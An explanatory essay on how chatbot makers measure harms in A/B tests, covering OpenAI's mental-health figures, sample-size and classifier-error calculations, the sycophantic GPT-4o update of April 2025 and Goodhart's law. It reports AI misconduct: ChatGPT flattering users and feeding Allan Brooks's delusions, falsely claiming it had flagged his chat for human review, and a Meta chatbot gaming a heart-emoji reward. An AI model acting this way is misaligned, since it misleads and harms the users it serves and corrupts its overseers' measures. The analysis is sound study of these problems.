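| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor replies after the October 2025 update, in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, on hard cases rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

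The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs. The three groups of users overlap.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts the shares into about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rates, that would be 630,000 people in the first group and 1.35 million in each of the others, but neither that update nor the one in May 2026 gave new rates.

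凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, says that by OpenAI's count teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. When a reminder to take a break appeared, nearly half stopped within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that its measures work, but without a control group we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway.

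The October 2025 shares measure how many users show signs of crisis, whether or not the chatbot contributed. Someone who arrives in a manic state would have been manic with either version, and random assignment puts about as many such people in each group. An update directly changes the chatbot's replies, so a company could count the users who show signs of crisis and also receive a poor reply. This event is rarer, but an update can change its rate by much more, as the falls of 65% to 80% suggest. Those falls come from comparing model versions in live traffic, and OpenAI does not describe random assignment. The share of users who show signs of crisis is still worth tracking, because a chatbot can also make a user's condition worse over several conversations.

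Judging replies is harder than spotting a crisis. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, compared with 50% for coin tosses. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians agreed in 97% of cases on the simpler task of deciding whether a conversation on the mental-health app Ash contained signs of suicide risk or self-harm. A metric based on replies is closer to what the company controls, but clinicians agree less about what counts as a desirable reply. Even a classifier that perfectly copied one clinician's ratings would disagree with another clinician's about a quarter of the time.

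OpenAI also warns that small differences in method can change its figures considerably because the events are rare. It describes the problem as a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags). Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is unsafe, and the system catches it but also wrongly flags one safe conversation in 1,000. Among 10,000 conversations, it will flag about ten safe ones and one unsafe one.

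For this reason OpenAI also tests models on selected hard cases before release. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in the mental-health cases rose from 27% for the August 2025 model to 93% for the October one. A few dozen cases are enough to detect a difference that large, but OpenAI says the error rates do not represent average traffic. The GPT-5.1 system card reports early measurements from live use alongside these tests, because only live data can show how common a risk is and how users' behaviour changes.

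### The flags in the Allan Brooks case

A company can have a working classifier and still launch a harmful model if nobody uses the classifier to make decisions. Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Steven Adler, who had led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, went through more than a million words of the conversation with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

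This shows that the tools could detect the problem, but OpenAI probably wasn't running them on Brooks's chats at the time. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

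Brooks's complaints had no more effect. ChatGPT told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. When he wrote again to say he was reporting psychological harm, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes and a suggestion to use the thumbs-down button. A third attempt also failed. If OpenAI had been counting complaints of psychological harm as a guardrail, it would probably have put this one in the wrong category.

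OpenAI has since expanded its use of flags, mainly to deal with individual users. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team reviews conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others, and it can ban the account. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. Parents of teenagers can also receive alerts. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, reports that testers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that the link can take hours to become active and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked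 for long enough.

A guardrail metric demands less in one respect, because nobody has to reach the right person in time. The company only has to run the classifier over both groups, count the flagged users in each, and apply a rule it set beforehand. It could have done this in spring 2025 without any employee reading Brooks's messages.

Outsiders can do little to check whether a company does this. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes an earlier warning by Adler that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. These tests run before release, and OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether a rise in the live rates could stop an A/B test.

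### How many users it takes to detect a rise

Suppose a company does connect the two. The number of users it needs in each group to detect a rise from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂ is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here the false-alarm rate determines z_α, and the power determines z_β. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842, so the square of their sum is about 6.18.

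OpenAI's rate for signs of suicidal planning is 0.15%. If a new model raised it by a tenth, to 0.165%, the term in square brackets would be 0.001498 + 0.001647 = 0.003145. The difference between the rates would be 0.00015, and its square 0.0000000225. To detect that rise, the company would need 6.18 × 0.003145/0.0000000225, or about 864,000 users per group. For signs of psychosis or mania, which have a base rate of 0.07%, it would need about 1.85 million per group to detect the same relative rise.

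| Base rate | Users per group to detect a 10% rise | A 20% rise | A 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the complaints in the earlier example) | 128,000 | 34,000 | 6,100 |
| 0.15% | 864,000 | 226,000 | 41,000 |
| 0.07% | 1,850,000 | 485,000 | 88,000 |

Counting the affected users shows why the experiment needs so many people. Among 864,000 users, about 1,296 in the control group would show the signs, compared with about 1,426 in the treatment group. The difference is 130 people, with a standard deviation of about 52 from chance. Almost all the information comes from the affected users, and the rest are needed mostly to find them. If a harm is half as common, the company needs about twice as many users to collect the same number of cases.

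ChatGPT has enough users for a test of this size, since 864,000 people are about 0.1% of its weekly users. Most companies can't run a test this large, and even large companies often start with a much smaller one. With 100,000 users per group, the minimum detectable effect is a relative rise of about 31% from a base rate of 0.15%, or about 47% from a base rate of 0.07%.

A non-inferiority test needs roughly the same number of users. With a margin of 10% of a 0.15% base rate, each group needs about 823,000 users for a harmless change to have an 80% chance of passing.

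### What classifier errors do to these numbers

These calculations assume that the company knows who was affected. In practice it knows who the classifier flagged. If the classifier has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of unaffected users, and the true rate is p, the observed rate is

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the classifier flags 80% of affected users and wrongly flags 0.2% of unaffected users. If 0.15% of users are affected, it correctly flags 0.12% of all users and wrongly flags almost 0.20%, so the observed rate is about 0.32% and only 38% of the flags are correct. If the true rate rises by 10%, the observed rate rises by less than 4%, from 0.320% to 0.332%. To detect this increase, the company needs about 2.8 million users per group instead of 864,000.

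False positives increase the required sample size more than missed cases do. With 80% recall and no false positives, the company would need 1.08 million users per group. With perfect recall and 0.2% false positives, it would need 1.96 million. For the rarer signs of psychosis or mania, the same classifier raises the requirement from 1.85 million to about 10.2 million.

A false-positive rate of 0.2% may be optimistic. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians label 600 randomly chosen conversations from Ash without seeing the language-model judge's output. The clinicians found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in six. The judge flagged all six and five others, which gives it a false-positive rate of 0.84% and a precision of 55%. With only six real cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 54% to 100%, so the study is too small to estimate well how many cases the judge would miss.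 Most of the authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

The judge's precision depends on how common the signs are, and 1% of the conversations with Ash contained them. If a company applied a judge with the same error rates to a population where the rate is 0.15%, only about 15% of the flags would be correct. The company would need about 5.5 million users per group to detect a 10% rise.

Error rates also depend on whether the company counts flagged messages or flagged users. Suppose a classifier reads single messages and wrongly flags one in 10,000. A user who sends 100 messages in a week then has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag, well above the base rates in OpenAI's estimates. Requiring several flags per user would reduce the false positives, but it would miss people who mention suicide only once. Some signs also can't be detected from any single message. One Ash user had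 a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close it was, and the app's safety classifier did not flag later messages written only in that code.

The formula also requires that the classifier make the same errors in both groups. Suppose the new model is more engaging and people send 5% more messages. If false flags rise in proportion, from 0.20% to 0.21% of users, the observed rate goes up by 0.010 percentage points without any additional harm, while a real 10% rise in harm would add 0.012 points. It is more dangerous for the classifier to miss harm. If the new model phrases its replies in a way the classifier is worse at recognising, and recall falls from 80% to 73%, a 10% rise in harm would not show up in the observed rate. Adding users won't fix either problem, because both are biases rather than random noise.

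### Detecting a smaller rise with the same users

CUPED removes noise in the following way. Let Y be the outcome during the experiment and X the same measure from the weeks before. The company replaces Y with

Y − θ(X − X̄), where θ = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X)

and compares the groups on this adjusted outcome. X̄ is the average of X over both groups. Because X comes from before the experiment, the change can't have affected it, so the adjustment doesn't bias the comparison. It reduces the variance, and therefore the required number of users, by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the number roughly in half, in line with Rydberg's figure for Spotify.

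Rare harms seldom have such a correlation. If 30% of the users who showed the signs in the weeks before the experiment show them again during it, ρ is about 0.3 and the number of users needed falls by 9%, from 864,000 to about 787,000. If only 10% show them again, the number falls by 1%. A model that predicts risk from everything known about a user before the experiment might do better, but it can't help with new users or with people who become ill for the first time.

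Grading harm by severity can reduce the number of users needed by far more. A yes/no metric for severe harm doesn't count mild and moderate problems, which are more common. Suppose 2% of users have a mild problem, 0.5% a moderate one and 0.15% a severe one, and the company scores them 1, 2 and 3. If a new model raises all three shares by 10%, detecting the rise takes about 57,000 users per group when comparing average scores, but 864,000 when counting only severe cases.

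The gain depends on mild and severe harm rising together. If the new model increases only severe cases, the mild and moderate ones add noise, and the average score needs about 3.2 million users per group, nearly four times as many as the yes/no metric. The levels may well move together, since a model that flatters more will probably flatter everyone more. But a model could become better at correcting small errors while still confirming delusions, and the average score might then improve. A company that uses a graded score should keep severe cases as a separate guardrail.

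Human labels can correct a biased judge. The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which statisticians at Berkeley introduced in 2023. The company runs the judge over all N users in a group, has people label a random sample of n of them, and calculates

estimated rate = average judge label over N users + average of (human label − judge label) over n users

If the judge flags too many people, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate by the right amount on average. The company makes this correction separately for each group, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the judge makes different errors on the two models. This corrects for the fall in recall from 80% to 73%, provided the human labels are right.

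How much power the method adds depends on how often the judge is wrong relative to how common the harm is. If flattery occurs in 20% of conversations, and the judge misses it in 5% of all conversations and wrongly reports it in another 5%, the company needs about 38% fewer human labels than it would without the judge, provided it has enough judge labels. In the suicide example, the classifier above misclassifies about 0.23% of users while only 0.15% are affected, so the correction is noisier than the human labels would be on their own. A refined version of the method, which gives the judge less weight, saves about 30% of the human labels, but the company would still have to label more than 600,000 people in each group.

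For a rare harm, it is more efficient to have people check the flagged users. This removes the false positives and reduces the number of users needed in the example from 2.8 million per group to 1.08 million, but it requires about 3,500 human reviews per group. The reviewers shouldn't know which version a user had. They can't measure recall this way, because the missed cases are among the users the classifier did not flag, about one in 3,300 of them. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain about three missed cases.

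### Testing on people at higher risk

A company could also test on people who are more likely to be harmed. If it can identify people with a base rate of 3% instead of 0.15%, it needs about 42,000 users per group to detect a 10% rise, a twentieth of the original number.

These people are hard to identify. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Many such people have no earlier diagnosis, and their past chats may look ordinary. The topic of a conversation may be a more practical guide. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

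The ethical problem is that the company deliberately gives a possibly harmful model to people it believes to be vulnerable, usually without asking them. Running a smaller test also doesn't reduce the number of people harmed. A 10% rise means about 126 additional people with signs of suicidal planning in the test on 42,000 high-risk users, and about 130 in the test on 864,000 ordinary users. The numbers are close because detecting the rise takes about the same number of additional cases in either group. When the company selects only high-risk users, all of those cases occur among them.

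Medical researchers would ask for informed consent and set a rule for stopping early. A company that isn't prepared to do this can run the ordinary random test and analyse high-risk users separately, as long as it classifies them by what they did before the experiment. This exposes only people who would have taken part anyway, but it yields fewer high-risk users, so some of the gain is lost.

### Why "no significant harm" from a small test is weak evidence

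Suppose a new model raises the rate of signs of suicidal planning by 10%. If a company tests it on 100,000 users per group with a perfect classifier, the chance of an alarm is about 21%. With 10,000 users per group, the chance is about 8%, only slightly above the 5% chance of a false alarm with a harmless model. Even if the model doubled the rate, a test with 10,000 users per group would miss the increase more than a quarter of the time.

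The company can calculate how much a test with no alarm should lower its estimate of the chance of harm. Suppose it believes before the test that the model is equally likely to be harmless or to raise the rate by 10%. With 100,000 users per group, a harmless model would trigger no alarm 95% of the time, and the harmful one 79% of the time. If there is no alarm, the probability that the model is harmful falls from 50% to 0.79/(0.79 + 0.95), or about 45%. With 864,000 users per group, it would fall to about 17%.

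Equal counts in the two groups don't rule out a rise either. If 150 of 100,000 users in each group show the signs, the estimated effect is zero, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is a rise of about 19%. For a product with 900 million weekly users, a rise that large would mean more than 250,000 additional people showing the signs each week.

Companies can be tempted to discount small studies when the results are unwelcome and rely on them otherwise. In March 2025, OpenAI and an MIT lab published troubling findings about heavy users of ChatGPT, and safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. According to a New York Times investigation, some OpenAI staff objected that the study had too few participants and a weak design. The idea of break prompts lapsed for months. The staff's criticism may have been fair, but it would apply equally to a small A/B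 test that found no harm.

A pilot that finds no cases is perhaps the easiest to misread. If none of n users is affected, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). Stamatis and colleagues apply this rule to their sample of 600 conversations, in which Ash never failed to offer crisis resources to someone who needed them. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5% of conversations. For a harm with a base rate of 0.15%, a pilot on 600 people would find no cases about 40% of the time. If a new model doubled that rate, the pilot would still find none about 16% of the time.

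## Why did A/B tests approve the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025?

The A/B tests measured whether people liked the new version of ChatGPT and came back to it, and people did both. No metric in the tests tracked sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

Two accounts explain how the update was approved. One is OpenAI's post-mortem, published on 2 May 2025, a week after the release. The other is a New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on how clearly staff had warned about the problem.

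### How OpenAI reviewed an update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Each update involved reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that rate highly. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weights on these signals affect how the model behaves.

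According to the post-mortem, a finished candidate then went through several checks:

| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | A proxy for how useful the model would be |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Could block a launch |
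| Tests for hallucination and deception | False statements and misleading behaviour | Mostly tracked progress |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt | Informed the decision, with no formal veto |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Informed the decision |

The checks that could block a launch mostly screened for users who wanted to do harm. Sycophancy puts the user at risk, and the user may be enjoying the conversation.

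### The release and withdrawal of HH

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI confirms only that the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Its post-mortem doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or the size of any effect.

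HH also had to go through a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a weaker warning. It says some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off" and some were more concerned about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal review. In that case, staff had identified the problem by name before the launch, but the review had no place to record it.

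OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to the New York Times, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Allan Brooks's month of delusion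 came in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. The review process therefore seems to have let through at least two sycophantic updates, and OpenAI reversed only the more obvious one after the public outcry.

### Which explanations fit the record?

OpenAI's simplest explanation is that it had no test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but this work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The gap was avoidable, since OpenAI had recently named sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid, and its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. But a test alone might not have changed the decision, because OpenAI mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, and it could easily have treated a sycophancy score the same way.

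The metrics OpenAI did have made the problem worse, because flattery can improve thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and return rates. All three depend on the user's approval, so they aren't independent checks.

A good A/B test result may even have been evidence that the update was sycophantic. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in five is noticeably more sycophantic than the current model, and that these candidates win the test 80% of the time while the others win 50% of the time. The probability that a winner is sycophantic is then 0.16/(0.16 + 0.40), or about 29%, up from 20% before the test. The probability rises whenever sycophancy makes a candidate more likely to win, and choosing the best of several candidates strengthens the effect.

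According to the post-mortem, the April update also added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thus trained the model to earn user approval and then used approval to judge whether the model had improved, a typical setting for Goodhart's law.

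*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reposted by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*) traces this overlap back to earlier versions. The Wall Street Journal report describes how ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices, a method known internally as "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Similar comparisons produced an internal metric called the "win rate". One person who worked on the model said that with such training "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

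This account comes from unnamed people, but it explains why GG was already sycophantic in March. The post-mortem doesn't explain this, since a reward signal added in April can't have caused it. In its first statement, from late April, OpenAI also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models.

OpenAI also says that several changes, including those to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. This could explain why tests of the separate changes missed the problem, but not why the A/B test of HH missed it, because HH already contained the combination.

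The launched product may also have differed from the tested one. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". If the A/B test used a different message, its results would not fully apply to the release. The message probably mattered, since OpenAI says Sunday's change to it removed much of the negative impact. But it was probably a contributing cause at most, because Model Behavior had noticed the problem before the launch, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts affect a model's output less than changes in training do.

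The choice of metrics explains the good results, but OpenAI still had to decide how much to trust them. According to its post-mortem, the company considered whether to hold back the update solely because of testers' subjective concerns, even though the evaluations and A/B results were positive. It launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and now says this was the wrong call. Under a rule like Spotify's, where a gain in the primary metric can't make up for a failed guardrail, the testers' concerns could have blocked the launch despite the positive signals, but only if OpenAI had counted those concerns as a guardrail.

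### Why OpenAI watches return rates

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the New York Times that tracking usage was controversial inside OpenAI when it began in early 2023. Researchers had judged their work by how impressive their demonstrations were, and some asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

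OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the use of return visits as a metric by saying that a return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This argument is reasonable. Bing uses sessions per user for the same reason, and a company learns more from what people do over several days than from their reaction to one answer.

But people also return to things they depend on. OpenAI's research with an MIT lab combined a survey of more than 4,000 users with a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, so a higher return rate can't show by itself that users are better off. The research doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. Return rate can serve as a primary metric, but it needs a guardrail that doesn't depend on the user's approval.

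The pressure to increase usage continued after the rollback. In October 2025, according to employees who saw the message, Turley told staff that the newer and safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. According to Low's repost, Altman asked staff in December for "better use of user signals". One person who worked on GPT-4o recalled that training on these signals had given daily use a "wow" bump. OpenAI says it has adjusted its training so that user feedback doesn't have too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and testing.

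### Would a sycophancy guardrail have stopped the launch?

A sycophancy metric probably would have stopped HH, if a bad result could block the launch. Sycophancy is much easier to detect in an A/B test than a mental-health crisis because it is much more common. If it rises from 10% of conversations with the old version to 15% with the new one, and a perfect judge (a person or a language model) reads one conversation per user, about 540 users per group are enough to detect the rise with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. If the judge misses a fifth of the sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the test needs about 1,080 users per group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% takes about 11,600 users per group with a perfect judge, compared with about 1.85 million for the same relative rise in signs of psychosis or mania.

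OpenAI measured sycophancy this way a few months later. In early A/B tests, GPT-5's main model showed 69% less sycophancy in responses to free users and 75% less in responses to paying users than the latest GPT-4o, based on a random sample of responses. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. The similar results suggest that an offline test could have given a useful warning about HH before any user tried it.

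A guardrail would have had to measure more than compliments, because OpenAI says the April update also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The judge rating the responses would therefore also have to check at least whether the model changes a correct answer when the user objects, and whether it encourages a plan or grievance that a sensible friend would question. Users can't be the judge, and a language model trained on user ratings may also favour agreeable answers, so people would still have to check a sample of its labels.

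The guardrail should also cover sensitive subjects separately, because an overall average can hide a rise in a few of them. A 2026 Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, quoted by Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, higher rates than in other subjects.

Every launch also resets the baseline, which is a harder problem. The A/B test presumably compared HH with GG, the live version. If flattery had occurred in 5% of conversations at the start of the year, 10% under GG and 15% under HH, a guardrail would have blocked HH but left GG in place, with twice as much flattery as at the start of the year. To detect that increase, a company needs a fixed upper limit or a comparison with an older version as well as the current one. Neither would help much if the company was unwilling to give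 up GG's gains in maths and coding.

### Expert spot checks as a qualitative guardrail

The vibe check was the only step in the review that detected the problem. Experts doing a vibe check can notice something nobody has thought to define, whereas somebody has to suspect sycophancy before they can create a metric for it. The next harmful change in a model's personality may be something other than sycophancy.

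It's harder to say how much weight such a warning should have, because OpenAI didn't report in its post-mortem how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. If they object to half of all candidates, a veto would stop many good updates, and managers would soon ignore it. The concern about HH was also vague, at least in OpenAI's account, which made it easy to set aside in favour of quantitative results.

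A company can make the warning more precise with a small blind test. Ten testers could each talk to the old and new versions without knowing which is which, then name the one that flatters more. If the versions were equally flattering, nine or more testers would pick the new one only about 1% of the time. Such a result would show that the difference is noticeable, but not how much harm it does.

Spot checks would probably work better as a reason to pause and investigate than as an automatic veto. When the Model Behavior team said HH felt off, OpenAI could have taken about a thousand conversations from each group of the A/B test and had reviewers label them for sycophancy, which would have taken days at most. OpenAI instead weighed the testers' concern against the metrics when it decided to launch, although it could have used that concern to find out what the metrics had missed.

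### Which promised changes did OpenAI make?

OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as formal grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give spot checks more weight, add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and improve its A/B tests. In some cases, it planned to let users opt in to an "alpha" phase to try a model and give feedback before release. It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

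OpenAI introduced sycophancy tests quickly, as the GPT-5 results show, but it also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same grader produced both the reward and the test results, the results are less independent than they look. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the reduction in sycophancy but argues that targeting it directly may eventually make it subtler.

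OpenAI later added tests for related harms, starting with emotional reliance in October 2025. According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, OpenAI added simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant. In these simulations, later messages depend on the model's earlier replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also reports results from them.

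The evidence that OpenAI introduced the alpha phase it promised is weaker. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. This resembles the promised phase, but partners may notice different things from ordinary users who volunteer, and it is unclear whether OpenAI ever ran the phase in its original form.

Whether bad behaviour can now stop a launch is also uncertain, because good test scores don't show how OpenAI would have responded to bad ones. The Wall Street Journal reported that in December 2025 executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. The newspaper didn't say those employees were worried about sycophancy, so this is only weak evidence that the promise failed.

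GPT-4o shows more directly how a company can know about a problem and still keep the product. OpenAI replaced it as the default in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. When OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it still scored highest for sycophancy among the company's models, as Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*. OpenAI had a better justification for keeping GPT-4o than for giving HH to everyone, because subscribers had chosen it, but a user who has become dependent on a flattering model would make the same choice.

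On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). These records could eventually show outsiders whether anyone at OpenAI has stopped a launch over a model's behaviour since April 2025, and what the usage metrics were at the time.

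## What happens when people or models optimise for the metrics?

OpenAI both trained and tested ChatGPT on its users' approval, and ended up with the sycophantic update of April 2025. This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control an outcome. Similarly, a chatbot's return rate may be a good sign of quality until the company starts using it to choose models.

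*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising for a metric can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Four ways a metric stops tracking its goal

In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus something unrelated, so choosing high scores also selects for the unrelated part. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In a product experiment, the unrelated part may be random noise, which only makes the winner look better than it is, or it may be a real behaviour. Suppose a chatbot's return rate depends equally on how useful and how flattering it is, and the two vary independently between candidate versions. Out of 20 candidates, the one with the highest return rate will on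 average be 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in both usefulness and flattery.

The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes a metric outside the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. If most conversations last between five and 30 messages, the longer ones may well be more useful, but a company can infer little from them about a conversation of 1,000 messages, where the user may be unable to stop.

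A company can also raise a metric directly without improving what it was supposed to indicate, which is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) may learn to score longer answers higher, and the trained chatbot then writes longer answers that are no more informative.

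Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, so Meta trained a model to earn hearts. In an A/B test, the more heavily trained of two versions earned 28% more hearts. But with too much of this training, the model began to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". People often give a heart to close a friendly chat, so a warm goodbye can earn one without making the chat any better.

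In the adversarial variant, somebody with different aims reacts to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a product team that needs a low complaint rate can make the complaint form hard to find. The adversary could also be a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate a metric on purpose, but says that later models could plausibly do so.

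*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimising the metric does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal, and that long tails favour the strong form. For a chatbot, long tails would mean that a few candidate versions get enormous engagement for bad reasons. The harder a company selects for engagement, the more likely it is to pick one of them.

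### How much the best of many candidates overstates its gain

Suppose a company tests 20 new versions of a chatbot and launches the one with the largest measured gain in retention. The true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.5 percentage points, and each test has a standard error (σ) of 0.5 points. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71 points. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured gain will average about 1.87 × 0.71 = 1.32 points.

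Half the variance in the measured gains is noise, so on average half the winner's gain is noise too:

expected true gain = τ²/(τ² + σ²) × measured gain = 0.25/0.50 × 1.32 = 0.66 points

Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes it from a second loss, which arises because the apparent winner may not be the best candidate. In the example, the truly best of the 20 versions would gain 0.93 points on average, so the company loses about 0.27 points by picking the apparent winner.

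*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) corrects the results of Meta's experiments with a formula of this kind, using past experiments to estimate τ. Its version shrinks very large effects less, so that it doesn't erase a real breakthrough, but some of the exaggeration can remain. In this example, it would give about 0.88 points instead of 0.66.

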